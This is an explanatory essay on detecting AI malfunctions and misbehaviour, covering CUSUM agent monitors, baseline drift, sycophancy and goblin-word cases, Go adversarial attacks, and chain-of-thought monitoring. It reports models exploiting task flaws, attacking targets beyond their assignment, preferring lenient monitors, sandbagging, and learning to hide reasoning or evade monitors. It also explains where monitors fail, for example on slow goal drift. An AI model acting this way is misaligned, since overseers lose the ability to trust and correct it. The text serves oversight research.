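Checking values one at a time is a poor way to find a small, lasting change. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become significant. To look for an increase, the overseer takes these steps:

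1. Subtract the baseline average from the new value and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result *y*.
2. Subtract an allowance *k*, usually half the size of the shift worth detecting, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up.
3. Add the result to the running total *S*. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

In one line, *S* = max(0, previous *S* + *y* − *k*).

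The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example using random numbers, which could represent the minutes an agent spends on each task. The baseline average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, and the chart uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. From the eighth task on, the underlying average is higher by more than one standard deviation.

| Task | Minutes | *y* | *S* |
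|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at task 12. None of these values is unusual on its own, since each is within two standard deviations of the average. The most extreme of the chapter's 15 values is 60.7 minutes at task 4, before anything had changed. It raised *S* to 2.13, but *S* fell back almost to zero by task 7.

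A CUSUM test that keeps one running total for increases and another for decreases finds a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 observations on average. A rule that flags only single values more than three standard deviations from the average takes about 44. When nothing has changed, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 465 observations, so an overseer who applied it to every step of 50-step sessions would get a false alarm about every nine sessions.

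### The cumulative sum applied to agents

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used CUSUM to monitor agents as they worked. A small program learned from healthy runs to predict the wording of each next step, the model's certainty about its words, and the tools it used. The monitor added up the prediction errors and raised an alarm when the total went above the level that healthy runs normally reached. The study covers 2,823 runs, using three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the failed runs had planted faults.

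The monitor caught some kinds of failure more reliably than others. Across nine collections of runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of loops, in which the agent keeps repeating itself. It caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of the five collections that contained them. But it never caught more than 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document, because an agent can behave normally while using bad data.

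In a direct comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. An alarm was therefore about three times as likely in a failed run as in a healthy one. That may be useful where half the runs fail, but if the probability of failure were 1 in 10,000, an alarm would raise it to only about 3 in 10,000.

Simple checks did better on the same runs. One recalculated the agent's reported total from the results its tools had returned. It caught 60% of the failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. Another checked whether the agent had made every tool call the task required, and together the two caught 96%. The recalculation check's true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%, since a rate that high could produce no false alarms in 63 runs by luck. Even at that rate, its likelihood ratio would be about 13. But these checks apply to fewer tasks,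 because someone must know in advance what a correct run has to contain.

The monitor had more trouble with failures that nobody planted. Dubey collected 30 runs with 11 natural failures. The monitor ranked failed runs as no more suspicious than healthy ones, or even less suspicious, and caught one of three invented figures. In seven of the failures, the agent stopped without finishing, and a five-line completion check detected all seven. The sample is small, but it is a reason not to assume that results on planted faults will carry over to natural ones.

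Nearly all the monitors missed slow changes of goal, including the one that uses CUSUM, a method designed to add up small changes. It probably missed them because it predicts each step from the steps before it. If an agent moves away from its task a little at a time, each step is easy to predict from the last, so there is hardly any error to add up. Comparing the agent's steps with the original task would be more likely to reveal the change, though the only measure of this kind that detected slow drift did so weakly.

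### When the baseline itself moves

A baseline is specific to a model, its work and its users. Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model, Qwen 2.5, and then applied it to another, Llama 3.1, on the same tasks. The monitor wrongly flagged 75% of Llama's healthy runs. Given one failed and one healthy run, it would have picked out the failed one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Recalibrating it on Llama's own healthy runs raised that 53% to 89%.

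A company that rents a model may not know when to recalibrate its monitor. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that a provider can change the weights on its own schedule, so a model that a bank fully tested yesterday may be different today. They propose checking the provider's version number automatically and collecting at least 500 samples of an agent's reasoning before using it for high-risk work. A common shortcut for setting the alarm threshold is to split the baseline sample in half and measure how much the halves differ. In their simulation, this method flagged about 90% of the normal high-risk agents, because those comparisons used different amounts of data from the ones the monitor made in use.

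Anomalies can also come from a change in users. If a coding assistant becomes popular with security researchers, its sessions will contain far more hacking commands even if the model hasn't changed. To distinguish a change in users from a change in the model, an overseer can run a fixed set of prompts on every version. If the answers to those prompts stay the same while live traffic changes, the users are the more likely cause.

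Continuously updating the baseline with recent sessions would stop such false alarms, but it would also make any slow change in the model look normal. Axelsson warned that an attacker could exploit this deliberately, by gradually training the detector to classify break-ins as normal. Comparing new sessions with both the old baseline and the updated one is safer. There is little research on this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and only 14 were mainly about whether a validation stays valid over time.

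### What different anomalies help to separate

An anomaly is more useful when one explanation predicts it much better than other explanations do. The table ranks five anomalies from most to least useful. The order is a judgement, since the evidence comes from different systems and tasks.

| Anomaly | What it helps to separate | What it leaves open | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and report disagree | Failure from normal working | Whether it was a slip or deception | Experiment |
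| The same oddity appears in unrelated tasks | A cause in the model from a cause in one session | Whether the oddity matters | Well-documented case |
| The error persists after correction | A lasting cause from a random mistake | Whether the cause is a broken tool, a missing ability or a wrong goal | Small experiment |
| Effort goes far beyond the task | A stuck agent from a determined one, if the overseer looks at the steps | Whether the task was simply hard | Experiment for loops; mainly argument for wrong goals |
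| Behaviour changes when someone is watching | A response to oversight from faults that don't depend on the observer | Whether the model is concealing something | Mainly argument, with one indirect study |

The check that recalculated an agent's totals directly tests whether the agent's report matches its actions. A mismatch is good evidence of failure because a working agent seldom reports a total that doesn't match its own records. But many of the errors the check caught were arithmetic mistakes, and a deceptive agent could produce the same mismatch, so the overseer would need other evidence to distinguish a mistake from deception.

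To test whether errors persist, Dubey took 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer, returned each to an earlier point, and let the agent continue. With no further help, 16% came out right, so those errors were at least partly due to chance. When the agent was also told which check it had failed, 45% came out right. An error that persists despite such a hint probably has a lasting cause, but the cause may lie outside the model. In separate runs with planted faults, a retry usually corrected agents that had changed their goal. It didn't help agents with broken tools, because the tool returned the same broken result again. A model with a goal learned in training would plausibly also resist correction, but these runs didn't test that.

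An agent that uses excessive computing time may simply be stuck in a loop, as Auto-GPT was, or have a hard job. Many of the false alarms in *ADR* came from long, complicated sessions such as the analysis of a large codebase. The overseer learns more from how the agent used its steps. Repeating one failed command forty times suggests a loop, whereas trying forty different ways around an access restriction suggests that the agent is competently pursuing a goal. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the second description, but one incident can't show how often such persistence is innocent.

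A change in behaviour under observation could be very informative, because a server fault or a lack of ability shouldn't depend on who reads the log. But a model learns about its observer through text, and any change in the text can change the answer, so the overseer would have to compare the effect of mentioning an observer with the effect of mentioning something irrelevant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that monitoring can change the behaviour it measures even when nothing is wrong.

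*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers indirect evidence by letting models choose who would monitor them. Most of the models strongly preferred an AI monitor to a human one, citing its efficiency and the lower burden on people. When the researchers offered a junior, a senior and a lead human monitor alongside the AI, the models chose the AI or the junior monitor and rarely a stricter one. The researchers interpret this as a preference for leniency that contradicts the stated reasons. The contradiction is less clear than they suggest, because choosing the junior monitor is also consistent with wanting to reduce the burden on people, just as a considerate employee would take a small matter to a junior colleague to avoid bothering the boss.

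### Goblins

The best example of the same oddity appearing in unrelated tasks is trivial. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal habits, and included "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had noticed the word a few times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming, and the company didn't investigate further.

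The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. This is an argument from likelihood ratios, since the mentions were much more likely to be this concentrated if the cause involved the personality than if it was an internet fashion.

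The personality's instructions alone could have explained the habit, so the researchers looked at training. They compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the outputs with creatures. This reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. OpenAI thinks later training then reinforced the habit by reusing text that the model had written. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

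OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it also tended to mention goblins. The explanation comes only from OpenAI, which doesn't describe a training run that differed only in this reward. Such a run would have tested the explanation directly. Still, several observations that could have contradicted the explanation fit it.

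The goblin metaphors were harmless, and they were useful to overseers mainly because the word "goblin" is easy to count and otherwise rare. The same kind of reward could have encouraged a habit with no telltale word, such as agreeing too readily with the user.

### An update that felt slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version.

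OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

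The trial's good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. People tend to like a model that flatters them, so a trial that measures approval will go well whether the model has become more helpful or merely more flattering. A good result therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to distinguish the two. The trial also wasn't independent of training, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial included those ratings among its measures. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened an existing reward that had limited sycophancy.

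The testers' unease is harder to evaluate. The newsletter Interconnects argues that odd models are common during development and that diagnosing them is very hard. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, including the good ones, their unease also has a likelihood ratio near 1. The April case can't settle this, because people are more likely to remember a warning that came true. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release because of such impressions, even when the measurements look good. To find out how much weight these impressions deserve, it would have to record them for every update before release and count how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine.

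## Strange behaviour from a system more capable than its overseers

If a senior engineer objects that the supports in a bridge plan are too thin, they probably are. The objection is weaker evidence if the designer is much better at designing bridges than the engineer. Such a designer will sometimes choose thin supports for a reason the engineer can't see and sometimes by mistake, and the plans will look wrong to the engineer in both cases.

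An invented example shows how much less reliable experts' objections can become as AI systems improve. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them bad, and experts object to 90% of the bad decisions and 5% of the good ones. They raise 135 objections, of which 90, or 67%, are right. A later system makes only 10 bad decisions in 1,000. If the experts object at the same rates, they object to 9 bad decisions and about 50 good ones, so about 15% of their objections are right. But the later system also finds good options that the experts would have rejected. If they now object to 30% of its good decisions, only 9 of their 306 objections, or 3%, are right.

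The fall from 67% to 15% is due only to a lower base rate. The further fall to 3% happens because the system has become more capable than its experts, which lowers the likelihood ratio of an objection from 18 to 3. An objection is still informative at that ratio.

### Two strange moves in Seoul

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to enclose territory and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them.

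DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Conn likewise wrote in *The Human Dethroning Continues* (2016), on the day of the game, that many commentators had suspected errors in moves that later gave the program an advantage.

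In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 surprised the commentators and AlphaGo answered it badly. According to NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis tweeted that the program had made a mistake at move 79 but hadn't realised it until move 87. He clarified that "realised" referred only to the output of the value network, which estimates AlphaGo's chance of winning. The estimate was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87, and AlphaGo eventually resigned.

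An overseer watching live could not have used rarity to tell the brilliant move from the blunder. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for the move with which Lee turned the fourth game in his favour. Expert opinion had become unreliable too. A match report on techyes (2016) says commentators were unsure whether AlphaGo's baffling moves in that game were mistakes or strategies that would eventually work. Their uncertainty was reasonable, because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a nearly certain win by one and a half points over a likely win by 20, so a move that lost points could still be correct.

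AlphaGo's own estimate of its chances was favourable in both games. In the second game, it gave AlphaGo a high chance of winning from about halfway, when the professionals couldn't tell who was ahead, and it was right. In the fourth game, the estimate was wrong for eight moves. Its sharp fall at move 87 was a real warning, but it came too late to prevent the damage to AlphaGo's position.

Some of AlphaGo's later moves in the fourth game were easier to judge. SmartGo's *Wishful thinking* explains that moves 87 and 161 were threats that an opponent could easily refute. AlphaGo's search gave some weight to the possibility that Lee would ignore the threats, which made useless moves look slightly promising. A much weaker player could have found the refutations during the game without understanding the rest of the board.

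Move 79 had no such obvious refutation. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* quotes Hassabis as saying after the game, "We're not sure what happened yet." *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the next day Redmond, a professional player, had reviewed the game and was convinced that Lee's celebrated move 78 didn't work. If he was right, AlphaGo missed a correct answer to it. Redmond was probably a much weaker player than AlphaGo, but he could spend a day on one position and already knew where the game had turned.

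The result of a game doesn't settle whether a particular move was good, because a strong player can win despite a bad move. AlphaGo won the fifth game after an early move that, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea.

### Superhuman programs that lose to bad players

AlphaGo made its error against one of the best players alive, but later Go programs, stronger than any human, have lost to opponents that a beginner could beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

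The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A hard-coded rule about passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained another attacker against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

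This attacker lost to human amateurs and beat KataGo only because it had found positions that KataGo misjudged. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

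KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions and tried their own repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives both teams' results. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best humans.

| Version of KataGo | Repair | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
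|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Some training games start from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More training of the same kind | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | The same | 512 | 91%, with a new trick that doesn't use a ring |
| May 2024 | Positions from the two previous attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' own | Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |

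The repairs worked well against attacks included in KataGo's training, but new variants kept beating it. Humans find the variants much alike and about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker in the last row with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the version it beat. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a quite different one, and ring attacks beat that too.

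A system with high average skill can therefore still fail in particular situations, including ones that a novice would handle correctly. People, including professional players, had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. An overseer who reviewed years of KataGo's ordinary games would have found almost nothing wrong.

It is less certain how far this applies beyond Go. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier domains in which to make a system robust, because the programs are so strong and an attacker can make only legal moves. The win rates come from deliberate searches for weaknesses, so they don't measure how often a weakness would appear by chance.

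### When checking is easier than producing

An amateur watching the ring attack could see that KataGo was wrong because a capture is easy to verify. Many answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people several minutes, but anyone can check in seconds that 89 × 97 is correct, even if the answer came from a guess or a faulty computer.

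Mathematical proof can work in the same way. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI translated many but not all of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before.

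An overseer can trust a complete Lean proof without understanding the model that wrote it, or even the proof. The proof must be complete because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step. The Lean proofs that OpenAI published in August for ten long-standing problems had no such gaps, according to Quartz (2026). Someone still has to read the statement that the computer checked. If a manuscript claims a result for all whole numbers but the Lean version covers only even ones, even a flawless proof doesn't establish the manuscript's claim. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, but a specialist may need to confirm that its definitions mean what they should.

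The manuscripts without a Lean proof may also be correct, but a reader can't infer that from the model's ability. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. Students make this kind of mistake, but here it came from a model that OpenAI credits with solving hundreds of open problems. A student could also confirm the error once someone had pointed to the line, but finding that line among 722 manuscripts is hard.

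Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports secondhand that an OpenAI representative said about half of the results were released without full verification. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that expert review of major results usually takes months or years. Until that review is finished, the model's overseers have hundreds of outputs that could be either breakthroughs or malfunctions.

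### Advice whose results arrive late

A mathematical argument is at least written out in full. If an AI system advises a company to close its most profitable factory, the reasons depend on what customers and competitors will do over the next five years. The advice will probably look wrong to the directors, as AlphaGo's move 37 looked wrong to the commentators. But the commentators had to wait only a hundred moves to see whether the move worked, and AlphaGo could play thousands of games to show how good it was. The company can close the factory only once, and if profits rise afterwards, nobody will know whether they would have risen more with the factory open.

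Scientific advice is easier to test, because researchers can run experiments, but these may also take years. In a case Hassabis describes, Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, independently arrived at an idea about antimicrobial resistance that a team at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. The team could judge the system's answer at once because it had already done the work. Overseers can build similar tests from any finished research that the system hasn't seen. A good score makes the system's next hypothesis more credible, but KataGo's record shows that the score may mean little for an unfamiliar kind of question.

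### The argument that overseers cannot diagnose a superior mind

These difficulties suggest a general argument:

1. To recognise a bad decision, an overseer must know what a good one would have been.
2. A system more capable than its overseers makes good decisions that they could not have found.
3. So they cannot tell its bad decisions from its good ones.
4. To diagnose a malfunction, overseers must be able to tell bad decisions from good ones.
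5. So overseers cannot diagnose a malfunction in a system more capable than they are.

The argument works only if the system is better than its overseers at every decision, but "more capable" normally means better on average. For example, KataGo is far better than an amateur at Go overall, but worse at seeing that a ring of stones is about to be captured. But the overseers may not know in advance which decisions are the exceptions, so the argument's other premises also matter.

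Partial checks are a counterexample to the first premise. A reader can find a sign error in a proof without being able to prove the theorem, and a Go player can refute a bad threat without knowing the best move. The directors can check whether the sales figures in the advice are real and whether its sums are correct. They could also ask for predictions they can test early, such as how many orders the company will lose by March. But advice based on real figures and correct sums can still be ruinous, and a plan's forecasts can be accurate for a year before the plan fails.

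Overseers can also look for contradictions, because they can see that two answers conflict without knowing which is right. This weakens the fourth premise. A program's estimates of its winning chances can contradict one another. If the estimates are accurate, the program should lose 100 of every 10,000 games in which it puts its chance at 99%, and 80% of those in which the estimate later falls to 20%. Since 80% of 125 is 100, the estimate should fall that far in at most 125 of the 10,000 games, or 1.25%. KataGo's confidence collapsed in game after game against the ring attack, which is strong evidence that its estimates were wrong in those positions. By the same calculation, accurate estimates could fall from 70% to 20% in up to 37.5% of games, so AlphaGo's collapse in the fourth game was weak evidence of a fault.

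Consistency tests can't detect errors that a system makes consistently. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was steady for most of each game it lost, and often didn't fall until the ring of stones could no longer be saved. An overseer who relied on contradictions would have noticed the failure only one move before it was obvious to everyone.

Another system can supply knowledge an overseer lacks. If two programs of similar strength disagree about a position, one of them has misjudged it, so the overseer knows which position to examine but not which program is right. If they agree, the overseer can be more confident only to the extent that the programs fail independently. Human players have used the ring attack to beat several other leading Go programs besides KataGo, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The weakness also survived a change of network, so Tseng and colleagues suspect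 that it comes from self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself. A panel of such programs could all have misjudged the same losing position. An amateur would have given a better second opinion because people learn the game differently.

Large language models may also share weaknesses, since developers train them on much of the same text, and this limits the use of one AI system to review another's work. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that an essayist writing about OpenAI's manuscripts asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results. The model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The verdict could be right, but an older model was assessing the work of a newer and apparently stronger one, so it could also be the same mistake that the commentators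 made about move 37.

An AI reviewer is much more useful when it identifies a particular fault. If it reports that a sign changes between two lines of a proof, a person can check those lines, and the reviewer's own reliability hardly matters. The system that produced the work can also point to evidence, though overseers then have to decide how far to believe the rest of its explanation. This method fails when there is no short way to demonstrate the fault. If a system advises a company to close a factory and the reviewer objects, the reviewer can offer only its own forecast of what customers will do, and the directors are no better able to check that forecast than the original advice.

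## Evidence from what the system says

When an AI model leaves a hotel bill out of an expense claim, an overseer can't tell from the claim alone whether the model added up the receipts wrongly or was keeping the total under the company's limit. But if the model had written "Total is over £500, so leave out the hotel" before submitting the claim, an overseer who read that line would have good reason to suspect a wrong goal, even without rerunning the task under a higher limit.

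The overseer could also ask the model afterwards why the bill was missing, but the reply would be weaker evidence than the chain of thought. The model may have used its chain of thought to work out the claim. It would write the reply only later, and could produce a plausible one just by reading the conversation, as anyone else could.

### Why reasoning can reveal what an answer hides

Training rewards final answers that look good, so the chain of thought often reveals more about misbehaviour than the final answer does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that when reinforcement learning rewards only the result, nothing directly discourages a model from writing something incriminating on the way. Its examples include "Let's hack", written by models that exploited flaws in a task, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to",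 which also shows the overseer a likely cause.

Most language models also sometimes need to write things down because of how they are designed. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and information about each word moves only upwards through the stack. The top layer produces the next word, which the bottom layer can read at the following step. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through writing, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point.

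Even when a task is hard enough that a model has to write out its reasoning, the text may leave out the incriminating part or be hard for a reader to understand. Planning to copy a model's weights to another company's servers without anyone noticing probably requires a lot of reasoning, but deleting a folder takes one command. On easier tasks, models may write out their reasoning only from habit, which can change.

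A model's chain of thought can help show whether it knowingly broke a rule. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges that included targets outside its assignment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra considered the limits of the assignment in every session of one subset, yet it often attacked targets beyond them. The model therefore probably didn't just overlook the limits. But Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, so these sessions don't show what it would do if it believed the targets were real.

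### Measuring what a reader can learn

Monitorability is how well a reader can infer facts about a model's behaviour from the record it leaves. OpenAI measures it with tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One model does a task, a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers check the answer against facts they have established separately. There are three types of question:

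- Did a change to the task, such as an added hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take to solve a problem that has only a few possible solutions?
- Does the result have a particular property, such as code that cheats on its tests?

The score is the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

One score for monitors multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of sessions without misbehaviour that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, while one that catches 80% of the misbehaviour and leaves 90% of the other sessions unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Like most scores for monitors, this one leaves out the base rate, which is how often misbehaviour occurs.

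OpenAI also finds that monitors given the chain of thought do substantially better than monitors given only the actions, and that longer chains generally improve monitoring. The chain of thought helps most when the action itself is ambiguous. A wiped database is suspicious whatever the model wrote, but a low test score could reflect a lack of ability or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging.

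### Whether the reasoning gives the real causes

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. To test this, researchers can ask a question, add a cue that favours one answer, and see whether the model switches to it. If it does, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than earlier models did, but cautions that this doesn't make them highly faithful.

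How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the model never mentions hints that aren't there, it is about 18 times as likely to be silent when there is no harmful hint as when there is one, so its silence is good evidence that there was no harmful hint. Its silence is almost no evidence about helpful hints, because it leaves them unmentioned more than 98% of the time. Overseers would particularly want to know about a leaked answer key, which is presumably a helpful hint.

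Another method is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Researchers have cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and reworded them. If the answer stays the same after they add a serious mistake, the written steps probably didn't produce it. *RFEval* (2026) inserted reasoning that argued for a wrong answer, so a model that followed it faithfully got the question wrong. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the paper found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness.

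*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, although models tended to be less certain of answers that came with unfaithful reasoning. So an overseer can't treat a long run of correct answers as evidence that the reasoning given for them is faithful.

A chain of thought can be useful without being fully faithful, since it may reveal what a model plans to do even if it doesn't explain why. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two simpler properties, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Neither measure would expose a clear and complete argument that the model made up to justify an answer it had reached in another way.

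### A newer model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes there. When researchers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI emphasises that its findings about evasion come largely from tests of this kind, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

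However, monitorability also fell in tests where nobody had encouraged the model to hide anything. Most of that drop came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. In two groups of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion, the gap remained even between chains of similar length. In those tests, the researchers' change to the task affected Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

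OpenAI tested how well models could control their reasoning by adding instructions such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, researchers asked a trivia question and told the models to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly.

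Astra evidently didn't need written reasoning for that question, and it can do many more tasks without it than earlier models could. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires written reasoning. If it can't, the most elaborate kinds of misbehaviour should still leave traces in the chain of thought.

OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's control has increased. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise the chain of thought to any significant extent, and that the model's architecture isn't responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were nevertheless alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers. These run text through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more reasoning before writing a word. The experts mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could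 read a model's reasoning at all.

Lower monitorability also makes some good news about Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The monitor normally reads the chain of thought as well as the actions, so it may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting data from cloud storage, but more plausible for subtle sabotage.

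### Odd wording

Chains of thought can look disordered even when nothing is wrong. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 a physics question with an instruction about capital letters, the model got the physics right, although its reasoning began, "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction". Sol also got the physics right, although its reasoning for the same question contained the phrase "We need need comply".

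Strange wording in a model's reasoning could be compression, since a model can save space by dropping small words if training penalises long chains of thought. It could also be an artefact of rewarding only the result, which does nothing to keep the reasoning in good English. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained this way drifted away from legible English. A meaningless verbal habit can also spread, as mentions of goblins did in OpenAI's models. But a faulty server or a session that has drifted could also produce strange text, and an overseer would want to know about either.

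These explanations lead to different predictions. If a strange phrase is shorthand, deleting it should make the answers worse, while replacing it with plain words of the same meaning should not. If it is a leftover habit, deleting it should not affect the answers. If it is a sign of disorder, it should appear more often in sessions that go wrong than in sessions that go well. If the disorder comes from a server fault, the phrase should also appear more often on some machines than on others. The replacement test works only if someone knows what the phrase means.

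Bland wording can be just as ambiguous. In some of OpenAI's coding tests, Sol's reasoning openly described a workaround as getting around a restriction, while Astra's presented it as ordinary programming. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment. It may be more like people finding respectable reasons for what they were going to do anyway.

### Asking a model about its own state

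A model that describes its inner state may only be repeating what people have written, as LaMDA may have done. Conversation alone can't settle this, because the overseer doesn't know what the right answer is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around the problem by putting something into the model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed:

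1. Find the pattern of activity that represents a word, such as "bread", by the same kind of subtraction that gives a persona vector.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activity, and that in some trials there will be no injection.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activity, without changing the text it reads.
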